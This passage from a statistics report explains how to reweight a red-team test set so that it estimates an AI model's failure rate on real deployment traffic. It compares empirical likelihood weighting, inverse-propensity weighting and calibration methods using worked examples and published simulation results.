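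Owen proved that empirical likelihood ratios behave in large samples like likelihood ratios from an ordinary parametric model, so analysts can use them to build confidence intervals. *A selective review on calibration information from similar studies* traces empirical likelihood to a 1968 survey-sampling method by Hartley and Rao and repeats Owen's description of it as "a bootstrap that does not resample."

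Two later papers supplied most of what ELW needs. *Empirical Likelihood for Linear Models* (Owen, 1991) showed that imposing known facts about a population as constraints gives more precise estimates of its unknown features. *Empirical Likelihood in Biased Sample Problems* (Qin, 1993) extended the method to samples that over-represent some kinds of observation. In ELW, the biased sample is the red-team set and the known fact is the size of the log.

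### The likelihood of a red-team set

Suppose a rule picks each prompt in the log independently, with a known probability $\pi_i$. Let $p_i$ now be the share of deployment traffic that tested prompt $i$ will represent. The chance that a random deployment prompt is prompt $i$ and that the rule picks it is $p_i\pi_i$. The chance that the rule passes over a random deployment prompt is $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the average selection probability. Multiplying these chances over the $n$ tested and $N-n$ untested prompts gives the likelihood:

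$$L=(1-\alpha)^{N-n}\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\pi_i.$$

The untested prompts enter only through their number. ELW ignores what they contain and even what their selection probabilities were.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The $\pi_i$ are known constants, so the analyst needs to maximise only

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i+(N-n)\log(1-\alpha).$$

Two constraints apply. The weights must add up to one, and the weighted average of the selection probabilities must equal $\alpha$:

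$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i=1,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(\pi_i-\alpha)=0.$$

The second constraint corrects the selection bias. Without it, the weights would not depend on the selection probabilities, and the most likely weights would all be $1/n$. The estimate would then be the raw share of failures in the test, 18.1% in the running example instead of 1.19%.

### Solving for the weights

First hold $\alpha$ fixed. The problem then has the same form as Owen's, with $z_i=\pi_i-\alpha$, so the solution is

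$$p_i=\frac{1}{n\{1+\lambda(\pi_i-\alpha)\}}.$$

Next, choose $\alpha$. Raising it slightly increases the first term of the log-likelihood at the rate $n\lambda$ and reduces the second at the rate $(N-n)/(1-\alpha)$. At the maximum the two rates are equal, so

$$\lambda=\frac{N-n}{n(1-\alpha)}.$$

Substituting this into the second constraint leaves one equation with one unknown:

$$K(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_i-\alpha}{\xi_i-\alpha}=0,\qquad \xi_i=\frac{n}{N}+\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)\pi_i.$$

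This equation can have several solutions, but only one makes all the weights positive. Liu and Fan show that it lies between the smallest $\pi_i$ and the smallest $\xi_i$. Over that range $K$ falls steadily from a value of at least zero towards minus infinity, so it crosses zero exactly once. The computer can therefore find the solution by bisection:

1. Evaluate $K$ at the midpoint of the range.
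2. Keep the upper half if $K$ is positive and the lower half if it is negative.
3. Repeat until the range is as narrow as required, and call the result $\hat\alpha$.
4. Calculate $\lambda$ and the weights from $\hat\alpha$, and add up the weights of the prompts on which the model failed.

The formula for the weights becomes easier to interpret with a quantity that Liu and Fan use in their proofs, $\delta=(n/N-\hat\alpha)/(1-n/N)$. Substituting it gives

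$$p_i=\frac{1+\delta}{N(\pi_i+\delta)}.$$

The inverse-propensity weight on the same scale is $1/(N\pi_i)$. In effect, ELW adds a constant $\delta$ to every selection probability before inverting it, then multiplies every weight by $1+\delta$, choosing $\delta$ so that the weights sum to one. When the inverse-propensity weights sum to more than one, $\delta$ is positive. A small positive $\delta$ hardly changes the weight of a prompt with selection probability 0.09 but can greatly reduce the weight of one with probability 0.0001. When the inverse-propensity weights sum to less than one, $\delta$ is negative and the largest weights grow.

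In the running example, the inverse-propensity weights add up to one, with 0.99 on the ordinary prompts and 0.01 on the attacks. $\delta$ is zero, and IPW, normalised IPW and ELW all give 1.19%. The methods differ only when the test contains more or fewer prompts of some kind than the selection rule would produce on average.

### Why the weights stay finite

Since no selection probability exceeds one, $(1+\delta)/(\pi_i+\delta)$ is at least one, so every ELW weight is at least $1/N$. The weights add up to one, so none can exceed $1-(n-1)/N$. So no weight can be more than $N$ times another, whatever the selection probabilities.

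Liu and Fan state a bound of this kind as Proposition 1 of their preprint (Lemma 2.1 in the published version). It concerns the ratio $\kappa$ of the largest weight to the smallest. The version proved by Liu and Fan, in *Supplementary material for “Biased-sample empirical likelihood weighting for missing data problems”*, is

$$\kappa\le\frac{N}{\varepsilon^3},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller than both the gap between the highest and lowest selection probabilities and the untested share of the log. The main paper prints $n$ in place of $N$, which is too strong. If one tested prompt has $\pi=0$ and the others have $\pi=1$, the ratio is exactly $N-n+1$, which can be far larger than $n/\varepsilon^3$.

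The bound contains no $1/\pi_i$, so it holds even when the smallest selection probability is zero, where IPW would divide by zero. But under this bound, one tested prompt in a log of a million could still get nearly all the weight.

A prompt whose true selection probability is zero can never enter the test, so a zero among the tested prompts means someone recorded or estimated the probability wrongly. ELW still produces an estimate in that case, so the analyst has to notice the mistake some other way.

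ELW also avoids a common failure of empirical likelihood, in which no weights satisfy the constraints. In Owen's original problem, no set of probabilities can make $z$ average zero if every $z_i$ is positive. With several constraints, the target must lie within the convex hull of the observed points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence Regions* (Owen, 1990) gives an algorithm that checks this. ELW always has a solution because it estimates $\alpha$ along with the weights, and $\hat\alpha$ can take a value within the range of the tested prompts' selection probabilities. If those probabilities are all equal, $\hat\alpha$ equals their shared value and every weight is $1/n$.

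### What the size of the log contributes

Normalised IPW already gives weights that add up to one. To explain what ELW adds, Liu and Fan split the likelihood into two factors:

$$L=\underbrace{\alpha^{n}(1-\alpha)^{N-n}}_{\text{how many prompts the rule picked}}\times\underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i\pi_i}{\alpha}}_{\text{which prompts it picked}}.$$

Maximising the second factor alone gives the normalised IPW weights. ELW maximises both factors together, so it also uses the number of prompts the rule picked, $n$ out of $N$. That number is informative because a log full of prompts with tiny selection probabilities would have produced a small test.

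The same likelihood applies wherever researchers see only a selected part of a larger collection. *Empirical likelihood meta analysis with publication bias correction under Copas-like selection model* (2025) uses it to correct for publication bias, where the selected part is the published studies.

Two cases illustrate the difference that $N$ makes. In both, the log holds 10,000 prompts of two kinds. The rule picks each prompt in group A with probability 0.01 and each prompt in group B with probability 0.0001. Exactly one group B prompt enters the test. (What happens when none does is a separate problem.)

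| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's true share of the log | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Tested prompts from group A | 99 | 50 |
| Tested prompts from group B | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of the group B prompt under IPW | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight under normalised IPW | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Weight under ELW | 0.095 | 0.505 |

In case one, IPW gives each group A prompt a weight of $1/(10{,}000\times0.01)=0.01$ and the group B prompt a weight of $1/(10{,}000\times0.0001)=1$. The weights add up to 1.99, so normalising reduces the group B prompt's weight to $1/1.99=0.50$.

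For ELW, the condition that the weights add up to one is

$$\frac{99(1+\delta)}{0.01+\delta}+\frac{1+\delta}{0.0001+\delta}=10{,}000.$$

Multiplying out gives $9{,}900\,\delta^2+0.9801\,\delta-0.0099=0$. The root that makes all the weights positive is $\delta\approx0.0009517$, so the group B prompt gets

$$\frac{1.0009517}{10{,}000\times0.0010517}\approx0.095.$$

The 99 group A prompts share the remaining 0.905. Bisection on the range from 0.0001 to 0.010099 gives the same answer. $K$ is positive at the first three midpoints, 0.0051, 0.0076 and 0.0088, and negative at the fourth, 0.0095. After 20 steps the range is narrower than $10^{-8}$, which gives $\hat\alpha\approx0.00906$.

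The number of tests explains why ELW gives such a different weight from normalised IPW. If half the log belonged to group B, the average selection probability would be about 0.005, and the rule would have picked about 50 prompts. It picked 100, which is seven standard deviations above that. Under the ELW weights, the expected number is 91. The full likelihood is about 34 million times higher with the ELW weights than with the normalised IPW weights.

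The ELW weight is still nearly ten times group B's true share because the test was unusual. If a log has 100 group B prompts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, only about 1% of tests will include one. If the model failed only on that prompt, the estimated failure rate would be 100% under IPW, 50% under normalised IPW and 9.5% under ELW. ELW has the smallest error of the three, but the error is still large because group B makes up only 1% of traffic.

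ELW depends little on the exact size of a tiny selection probability. Setting the group B prompt's selection probability to zero in the same calculation raises the prompt's ELW weight only from 0.095 to just under 0.100, but makes its IPW weight infinite.

Case two has the same group B prompt and about half as many group A prompts. The equation becomes $9{,}949\,\delta^2+49.985\,\delta-0.005=0$, with $\delta\approx0.0000981$, and the group B prompt gets

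$$\frac{1.0000981}{10{,}000\times0.0001981}\approx0.505.$$

A log of only group A prompts would have produced about 100 tests. The rule picked only 51, which suggests that about half the log had a very low chance of being selected. ELW therefore gives the group B prompt five times as much weight as in case one, even though its selection probability is the same. The weight of 0.505 almost matches the true share of 0.5, but one reply is very little evidence about how often the model fails on half of its traffic.

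### When the developer knows α

In both cases, a developer could do better. Someone who wrote the selection rule can apply it to every prompt in the log and average the results, which gives $\alpha$ exactly: 0.009901 in case one and 0.00505 in case two. With only two groups, the constraint then determines group B's share $s$ without any help from the likelihood:

$$0.01(1-s)+0.0001\,s=\alpha.$$

The solutions are $s=0.01$ and $s=0.5$, the true shares. ELW is close in case two but far off in case one because it estimates $\alpha$ from the test instead.

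Liu and Fan treat $\alpha$ as unknown so that the weights always exist. They suggest that using its known value might improve confidence intervals in some designs, at the risk that no weights satisfy the constraint. For example, if $\alpha$ were fixed at 0.009901 and a test contained only group A prompts, no weights could satisfy the constraint, because every selection probability would be 0.01.

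*Nearly optimal capture-recapture sampling and empirical likelihood weighting estimation for M-estimation* (2022), a follow-up paper on drawing small samples from very large datasets, adds auxiliary information to make the estimate more precise. When the improved weights don't exist, it uses Liu and Fan's weights instead. A developer with a full log could use the same method.

### Precision in large samples

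Liu and Fan's Theorem 1 compares the precision of the three estimators as the log grows. Let $B_{11}$ be the average of $1/\pi$ over deployment prompts, $B_{y1}$ the average of $y/\pi$, and $B_{yy}$ the average of $y^2/\pi$. (For a failure indicator, which is always 0 or 1, the last two are equal.) In large samples each estimate follows a bell curve centred on θ, with variance $\Sigma/N$, where

$$\Sigma_{\text{IPW}}=B_{yy}-\theta^2,$$

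$$\Sigma_{\text{Hájek}}=B_{yy}-2\theta B_{y1}+\theta^2B_{11},$$

$$\Sigma_{\text{ELW}}=B_{yy}-\theta^2-\frac{(B_{y1}-\theta)^2}{B_{11}-1}.$$

The term that ELW subtracts from the IPW variance can't be negative, so ELW is at least as precise as IPW. It is also at least as precise as normalised IPW, which is easiest to see by writing the contribution of each logged prompt to the error in the form

$$\frac{Dy}{\pi}-\theta-c\Big(\frac{D}{\pi}-1\Big),$$

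where $D$ again marks whether the prompt entered the test. The quantity in brackets averages zero. Its total over the log is positive when the test happens to include too many prompts with low selection probabilities, which tends to push the IPW estimate up. Subtracting a multiple of it cancels some of that error. IPW subtracts nothing ($c=0$), and normalised IPW uses $c=\theta$. ELW uses

$$c=\frac{B_{y1}-\theta}{B_{11}-1},$$

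which is the value that minimises the variance.

Khan and Ugander's adaptive normalisation is designed to reach the same optimum, but ELW reaches it in large samples without estimating $c$ separately. As with normalisation, the gain can be small when failures are rare.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The analyst knows the selection probabilities. With estimated probabilities, ELW is no longer guaranteed to be the most precise of the three.
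- The selection probabilities of the tested prompts are not all equal.
- $B_{11}$ and $B_{yy}$ are finite.
- The average selection probability stays strictly between 0 and 1 as the log grows.

The condition on $B_{11}$ means that ELW still has the overlap problem. The ELW weights exist however small the selection probabilities are, but the theorem doesn't cover a log in which tiny probabilities are so common that the average of $1/\pi$ is infinite. IPW needs the same condition. The last condition also doesn't fit red-teaming well, since a developer may test 1,000 prompts from a log of a million. The large-sample formulas can then be poor approximations unless the test includes a good number of prompts from every important group.

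The theorem also assumes that the rule decides on each prompt independently. If a developer instead makes $n$ separate draws and may draw the same prompt twice, ELW still works with $\pi_i$ set to $n$ times the probability of picking prompt $i$ on one draw. Liu and Fan prove that ELW is then more precise than normalised IPW, but they can't rank it against plain IPW in general. They can when failing prompts have a higher average $1/\pi$ than prompts as a whole, but a successful red team produces the opposite pattern.

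### How the estimates performed in simulations

Liu and Fan tested the estimators on simulated data with a known true mean, repeating every setting 5,000 times with $N=2{,}000$ units per dataset. They drew the selection probabilities from two distributions, one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed. Selection probabilities were below 0.01 for 10% of units in the heavy-tailed distribution and only 0.1% in the light-tailed one. Theorem 1 applied only to the light-tailed distribution, because the average of $1/\pi$ was infinite in the heavy-tailed one.

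Each outcome was a function of $\pi$ plus random noise. Liu and Fan used two functions, a cosine wave and a decreasing straight line, and ran each again with 5 added to every outcome. The noise had a standard deviation of either 1 or 0.1. The table gives the root mean square error, multiplied by $\sqrt{2{,}000}$, for some of the settings. Liu and Fan tried Ma and Wang's estimator with two choices of tuning, and the table gives the better result.

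| Tail | Relationship | Noise | IPW | Normalised IPW | Zong and colleagues | Ma and Wang | ELW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Cosine | 1 | 24.72 | 8.05 | 6.05 | 4.35 | 5.51 |
| Heavy | Line | 1 | 17.89 | 6.17 | 5.95 | 3.78 | 5.13 |
| Heavy | Line + 5 | 1 | 110.80 | 6.49 | 27.11 | 9.83 | 5.21 |
| Heavy | Line + 5 | 0.1 | 140.05 | 2.21 | 26.86 | 9.03 | 0.74 |
| Light | Cosine | 1 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 1.97 | 1.87 | 2.02 |
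| Light | Line | 1 | 2.06 | 1.81 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 1.72 |
| Light | Cosine | 0.1 | 1.49 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Light | Line | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

ELW was nearly unbiased in every setting and usually had the smallest error. With heavy tails it did far better than plain IPW, and it also beat normalised IPW throughout this set of simulations.

ELW did not always have the smallest error. With light tails and the cosine relationship, Zong and colleagues' thresholded estimator had a slightly smaller error, 1.14 against 1.17 with little noise and 1.97 against 2.02 with more. Ma and Wang's bias-corrected trimming outperformed ELW by a wider margin. In the worst case in the main paper, with heavy tails, the straight-line relationship and more noise, ELW's error was 35.7% larger, at 5.13 against 3.78.

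Liu and Fan's supplement includes an even heavier tail, where about a quarter of units had a selection probability below 0.01. With the straight line and more noise, ELW's error was 9.61, only slightly below normalised IPW's 9.65 and 81% larger than the 5.30 of Ma and Wang's estimator, the best method. In the same setting with 500 units, normalised IPW had a smaller error than ELW, 6.23 against 6.66.

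ELW's largest advantages came in the settings least like estimating a failure rate. Adding 5 to every outcome barely changed the errors of ELW and normalised IPW, whose weights always add up to one, but it greatly increased the errors of the other three estimators in the table. In one setting, the better version of Ma and Wang's estimator had 12 times the error of ELW. This difference matters when the average outcome is far from zero, but the average of a failure indicator is close to zero, so the settings without the added 5 are a better guide. The settings with the added 5 would be more relevant to a developer who estimated the share of safe replies.

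The low-noise settings are also a poor guide. When Liu and Fan cut the noise to a tenth, ELW's error fell by at least 69% with heavy tails and at least 42% with light ones, but a prompt's selection probability then almost determined its outcome. Whether a model fails on a particular prompt is much less predictable. In the running example, knowing that a prompt is an attack raises its chance of failure from 1% to 20%, so the result of most single tests is still uncertain.

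Weights that add up to one are still useful in practice. With ELW or normalised IPW, the failure and safe-reply rates add up to 100%, whereas under plain IPW they would add up to 199% in case one above. The ELW weights also don't depend on which prompts failed, so a developer can calculate them once and use them for every category of harm. Ma and Wang's correction must be refitted for each category.

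A second set of simulations more closely resembles a developer deliberately sampling risky prompts. Liu and Fan selected about 500 units from a population of 3,000, with probabilities proportional to a size variable $x$. When they selected each unit independently, ELW had the smallest error in all eight settings. When they fixed the sample size at 500, ELW did clearly worse than Zong and colleagues' estimator in one setting, where the outcome rose steeply with $x$, with an error of 5.03 compared with 2.79. When they made 500 draws with replacement, the errors were 5.28 and 2.79, and plain IPW also beat ELW, with an error of 4.27.

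Inverse-propensity estimators do well there because units with high selection probabilities also have high outcomes, which makes $y/\pi$ similar for most units. Adding up a fixed number of similar terms gives a stable total. Liu and Fan have a theorem that favours ELW under sampling without replacement, but it requires the dependence between selections to become negligible. Fixing the sample size violates that condition, since selecting one unit then makes the others less likely to be selected.

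Pinterest's system is much like this setting because it makes repeated draws with probabilities that rise with predicted risk. A developer who copied it and predicted risk well might therefore get a more precise estimate of the failure rate from plain IPW than from ELW.

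## The case for matching known averages of deployment traffic

Inverse-propensity weights and ELW both need selection probabilities, which don't exist when a red team writes its own prompts. Moment calibration instead uses averages of deployment traffic, such as the share of prompts about dangerous topics or the mean length of a conversation. The analyst chooses weights that make the red-team set match those averages, then adds up the weights of the prompts on which the model failed to estimate the deployment failure rate.

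Someone has to compute the averages from real traffic, but the analyst doesn't need the traffic itself. A developer could publish a dozen averages without revealing any user's prompts, and an outside laboratory could weight its own red-team set to match them.

Economists have used the same idea to correct small surveys. *Imposing Moment Restrictions from Auxiliary Data by Weighting* (1999) uses a US survey of young men that recorded both wages and test scores, but was small and had lost many participants. It weights the survey to match the education, experience and earnings of people in the 1980 census, which had no test scores. A traffic log is like the census because it is large and representative but does not record whether a new model fails.

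### Deriving the weights

Let $h(x)$ be the list of features the analyst has chosen, and let $m$ be their averages in deployment. The analyst gives each tested prompt a weight $p_i$ and solves

$$\max_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i=1,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,h(x_i)=m.$$

Maximising the sum of logs keeps the weights as even as the constraints allow. It also keeps them positive, because $\log p_i$ falls without limit as $p_i$ approaches zero.

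Since the weights sum to one, the last constraint is the same as $\sum_i p_i\{h(x_i)-m\}=0$. Attach a multiplier $\eta$ to the first constraint and a multiplier $n\lambda_j$ to each feature. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{p_i}=\eta+n\lambda^{\top}\{h(x_i)-m\}.$$

Multiply both sides by $p_i$ and add over all the prompts. The left side becomes $n$ and the right side becomes $\eta$, so $\eta=n$ and

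$$p_i=\frac{1}{n\big[1+\lambda^{\top}\{h(x_i)-m\}\big]}.$$

Substituting these weights back into the problem leaves only $\lambda$ to find. This is the dual problem, which is to maximise

$$D(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big[1+\lambda^{\top}\{h(x_i)-m\}\big]$$

over the values of $\lambda$ that keep every term in square brackets positive. The slope of $D$ equals $n\sum_i p_i\{h(x_i)-m\}$, so it is zero exactly when the weighted red-team set matches deployment. The original problem has one unknown per prompt, and the dual has one per feature. $D$ is also concave, so a computer climbing it can't get stuck on a false peak.

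### An example with one feature

Suppose a red team tests 300 prompts, 240 of them on dangerous topics, and such prompts make up 2% of deployment traffic. Let $h(x)$ be 1 for a dangerous topic and 0 otherwise, so $m=0.02$. The solution is $\lambda\approx39.8$, which gives

$$p_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1}{300(1-0.02\times39.8)}\approx0.0163,\qquad p_{\text{dangerous}}=\frac{1}{300(1+0.98\times39.8)}\approx0.00008.$$

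If the model fails on 48 dangerous prompts and one ordinary one, the raw failure rate is 16.3%. The weighted rate is 2.0%, of which the single ordinary failure contributes 1.6 percentage points.

The effective sample size is about 62, barely more than the number of ordinary prompts, and it would stay below 63 even if we tested another 10,000 dangerous prompts.

This example doesn't require empirical likelihood. The 60 ordinary prompts share a total weight of 0.98, and nothing distinguishes one from another, so each gets $0.98/60$. Each of the 240 dangerous prompts gets $0.02/240$ for the same reason. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification, and it takes one division per group. Division is also enough for any other set of non-overlapping categories, provided the analyst knows each category's share of deployment and the red team has tested prompts in all of them.

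### Raking, entropy balancing and linear calibration

The choice of objective matters when the known averages leave some freedom in the weights. In 1992 the survey statisticians Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal put many such choices into one framework. Their method starts from base weights $d_i$ and finds new weights $w_i$ that match the population's totals while staying as close as possible to the base weights. A function $G(w_i/d_i)$ measures the distance. *RAILS* (Chen, Guide and colleagues, 2025) gives two standard cases. Taking $G(u)=(u-1)^2/2$ gives linear calibration, also known as the generalised regression estimator. Taking $G(u)=u\log u-u+1$ gives raking, which an analyst can carry out by rescaling the weights to fit one feature at a time and repeating until all of them fit. Empirical likelihood corresponds to $G(u)=u-1-\log u$.

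Entropy balancing, a method from causal inference, minimises $\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ when the base weights are equal, so it gives the same weights as raking.

To see how far the objectives can differ, suppose a classifier scores each prompt's harmful intent as 0, 0.5 or 1. The red team tests 100 prompts at each score, and the model fails on none, 2 and 30 of them respectively. The developer knows only that the mean score in deployment is 0.02.

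| Method | Quantity minimised | Total weight at score 0 | Total weight at score 0.5 | Total weight at score 1 | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | $-\sum\log p_i$ | 97.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.34% |
| Raking, entropy balancing | $\sum p_i\log p_i$ | 96.1% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Linear calibration | $\sum p_i^2$ | 81.3% | 33.3% | −14.7% | −3.7% |

All three sets of weights sum to one and match the mean score exactly. Linear calibration meets these constraints by giving the riskiest prompts negative weights, so each failure on those prompts lowers the estimate, and the estimated failure rate is below zero. The other two methods can't produce negative weights or a negative failure rate, but one of their estimates is nearly three times the other.

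This disagreement is larger than the literature would suggest. *Oracle, Multiple Robust and Multipurpose Calibration in a Missing Response Problem* (2014) attributes the advantage of calibration to the matching itself, not to any particular objective. Lou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Preserving Covariate Adjustment via Empirical Likelihood in Randomized Experiments*, prove that empirical likelihood, entropy balancing and regression adjustment behave identically in large samples. But their proof is for clinical trials, where randomisation has already made each group resemble the whole, so the weights need only small corrections. A red-team set starts out very unlike deployment, and the objective determines whatever the averages don't determine about the weights.

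Lou and colleagues find a practical reason to prefer positive weights. They estimated the share of outcomes below each possible value, which can't fall as the value rises. With a regression-based correction, the estimated share fell at some point in all 2,000 of their simulated datasets. This can't happen with empirical-likelihood weights, which are always positive. A developer who grades harmful replies by severity would have the same concern, because the estimated share of replies at severity 3 or worse should never exceed the share at severity 2 or worse.

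### When the estimate is consistent

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the sample grows. Moment calibration with empirical likelihood is consistent for θ under either of two conditions.

One is that the failure probability is linear in the features, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta^{\top}h(x)$. Then

$$\sum_i p_i f(x_i)=\beta_0+\beta^{\top}\sum_i p_i\,h(x_i)=\beta_0+\beta^{\top}m=\theta,$$

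for any weights that satisfy the constraints. If the model in the example had failed on 0%, 15% and 30% of prompts at the three scores, all three methods would have returned 0.6%, including the one with negative weights.

The other condition concerns how the red-team set differs from deployment. In large samples, $np_i$ approaches $1/[1+\lambda^{\top}\{h(x_i)-m\}]$, which equals the density ratio $w(x_i)$ if $1/w(x)$ is linear in the features. According to *Entropy balancing is doubly robust* (2015), entropy balancing is consistent if either the outcome or the log-odds of selection is linear in the matched features. Linear log-odds mean that $\log w(x)$, rather than $1/w(x)$, is linear.

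The two conditions explain the disagreement in the table. If deployment traffic has shares of 97%, 2% and 1% at the three scores, the inverse density ratios are about 0.3, 16.7 and 33.3, which lie almost on a straight line, so empirical likelihood is right. If the shares are instead 96.1%, 3.7% and 0.1%, the logarithms of the ratios lie on a line, so entropy balancing is right. The developer's only known average is the mean score, which is about 0.02 in both cases, so the developer can't use it to choose between the two methods.

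If the developer also knew the share of traffic that scored exactly 1, the constraints would fix all three totals and the methods would agree. An analyst who has a score should therefore match the share of traffic in each of several score bands, not just the mean score. A model's failure rate is unlikely to rise linearly with a harm score, since a well-trained model may handle almost every prompt up to some score and fail often above it.

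Matching many features still doesn't guarantee correct weights. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, trained a neural network to estimate density ratios and forced it to match chosen averages. They write the remaining bias as

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\{w(x)-\hat w(x)\}\,f(x)\big],$$

where $\hat w$ is the estimated ratio. This bias does not shrink as the analyst tests more prompts. It is zero if the errors in the ratio are unrelated to failure, which is unlikely when testers look for wordings that work. In Enabe and Provasi's tests on real data, a bound on the error held less often than it should have. The shortfall tracked how much the mix of outcomes had shifted between the two datasets, a change that weighting on inputs alone does not repair.

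### When no weights satisfy the constraints

As in Owen's problem, weights exist only if the target averages lie inside the convex hull of the tested prompts' features. If all 300 prompts were on dangerous topics, no positive weights could bring the dangerous share down to 2%. The dual problem would have no maximum, because $D(\lambda)=300\log(1+0.98\lambda)$ keeps rising as $\lambda$ grows, and the software would report a failure to converge.

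With more features, the problem is harder to spot. Suppose every tested prompt has a dangerous topic, disguised wording or both, and each feature is present in some tested prompts and absent from others. In any weighting of these prompts, the dangerous and disguised shares add up to at least 100%, but in deployment they might be 2% and 1%. No weights can match those deployment shares because the red team never tested a prompt with neither feature, and such prompts make up at least 97% of traffic.

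This failure to find a solution is a useful warning that normalised IPW would not give. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, concludes that a convex-hull failure is "a statement about overlap," based on simulations of surveys where people's answers affect whether they respond. Across 12,000 simulated datasets, doubling the effective sample size multiplied the odds that a solution existed by 3.8. A solution existed in 56% of the cases in the lowest fifth by effective sample size, and in all of those in the highest fifth. A tenfold change in how well the data could identify the response mechanism made almost no difference.

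Weights that match the known averages can exist even when overlap is terrible. For example, adding one ordinary prompt to 299 dangerous ones makes the problem solvable, but that prompt then gets 98% of the weight and the effective sample size is 1.04. Analysts should therefore report the effective sample size even when the software converges.

Statisticians have several ways of forcing an answer, and each gives something up:

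- **Artificial observations.** *Empirical Likelihood Weighted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2020) notes that the convex-hull condition often fails with small samples or many constraints, and adds two invented data points that enlarge the hull without moving the sample's average. An older version adds a single point on the far side of the target. For the 300 dangerous prompts, it would be a prompt with a negative value for "dangerous", which can't exist. *Analysing Opportunity Cost of Care Work using Mixed Effects Random Forests* (2022) points out that an invented point changes all the other weights and also contributes an invented outcome of its own. In a red-team set, somebody would have to make up whether the model failed.
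- **Fewer constraints.** Chen and colleagues rank their features by importance and, when raking fails, drop the last one added and try again. This keeps every observation real, but the weighted sample may no longer match the population on the dropped feature, and here the feature that causes the failure may be the one that separates attacks from ordinary use.
- **Approximate matching.** The analyst can accept averages within some tolerance of the target. If the failure probability is linear in a feature, the resulting bias is at most the tolerance times the slope. This works for near misses. For the all-dangerous set, the tolerance would have to be 98 percentage points.

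### Adding constraints to known weights

Matching can also improve an estimate when the analyst knows the weights. Much of the evidence comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses records collected under an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would have performed. For example, a news site might use its log of which articles it showed and which ones readers clicked to estimate how many clicks it would have received under a different rule for choosing articles. Each record gets a weight $w$ equal to the probability of the logged choice under the new rule divided by its probability under the old rule. The site set both rules, so it can calculate the weights exactly, as can a developer who drew a red-team set from a log by a known rule.

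The density ratios in a sample seldom average exactly 1. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, use empirical likelihood to adjust the records' probabilities so that they do. They also match the average of a predicted reward to its value under the new rule. Their estimator, EMP, stays within the range of possible rewards, and its variance, given the logged situations and choices, is no larger than that of the rewards. Capping an estimate can also keep it in range but doesn't guarantee this limit on variance. In large samples, EMP's mean squared error is no larger than that of IPW, normalised IPW or the standard method that combines weights with an outcome model.

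Kallus and Uehara tested EMP on classification datasets that they converted into decision problems. The table gives root mean square errors, multiplied by 1,000, for the hardest setting, in which the old rule chose at random. REG, another of their estimators, uses the same predictions but sets its coefficients by least squares.

| Dataset | IPW | Normalised IPW | REG | EMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
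| SatImage | 26.0 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 13.7 |
| Pageblock | 27.2 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| PenDigits | 29.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 9.5 |

EMP had at most about half the error of plain IPW, but normalised IPW beat it on SatImage and nearly equalled it on PenDigits. EMP also had the advantage of using reward predictions, which neither form of IPW used. REG matched EMP almost exactly throughout, which suggests that the improvement came from the predictions and the constraints, and that empirical likelihood mainly guaranteed that the estimates stayed in range.

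Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019), in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, remove the predictions and keep only the constraint that the weights average 1. They solve the convex-hull problem by letting one unobserved record have positive probability, with the smallest or largest weight that the two rules permit. With $r_i$ for the observed outcome, their estimate is

$$\hat V=\rho+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i(r_i-\rho)}{1+\beta(w_i-1)}.$$

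A one-dimensional search finds $\beta$. The outcome of the unobserved record, $\rho$, can be anything from 0 to 1 because the data contain no information about it. This value cancels out once the sample contains both the smallest and the largest possible weight.

The running example shows how $\rho$ affects the estimate. Ordinary prompts have a weight of 9.9 and attacks a weight of about 0.011. If a test includes both, the constraint restores the correct shares of 99% and 1%, which is again post-stratification. Suppose a small test contains only attacks and the model fails on 20% of them. The formula then reduces to $\hat V=0.99\rho+0.002$, so the estimate can be anything from 0.2% to 99.2%, depending on $\rho$. The range is this wide because the test has no ordinary prompts. Karampatziakis and colleagues set $\rho$ to one half in their simulations, and a developer who did the same here would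 publish a meaningless estimate of 49.7%.

They compared the estimators on 40 datasets, each with three ways of collecting the data, for 120 comparisons in all. Their estimator was significantly better than normalised IPW in 19 comparisons, significantly worse in 4 and indistinguishable in 97. So for a single estimate, the simpler normalised IPW usually does just as well.

Empirical likelihood's confidence intervals are a stronger argument for using it. A 95% interval includes every value $v$ for which some set of probabilities satisfies the constraint, gives an average outcome of $v$ and has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the maximum. Because unobserved records can have some probability, the upper limit for a failure rate stays above zero even if the test produced no failures. In 2,400 trials, these intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time. The usual bell-curve intervals were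 about as wide but contained it 91.2% of the time. Intervals based on the binomial distribution contained it 99.6% of the time but were typically 2.9 times as wide.

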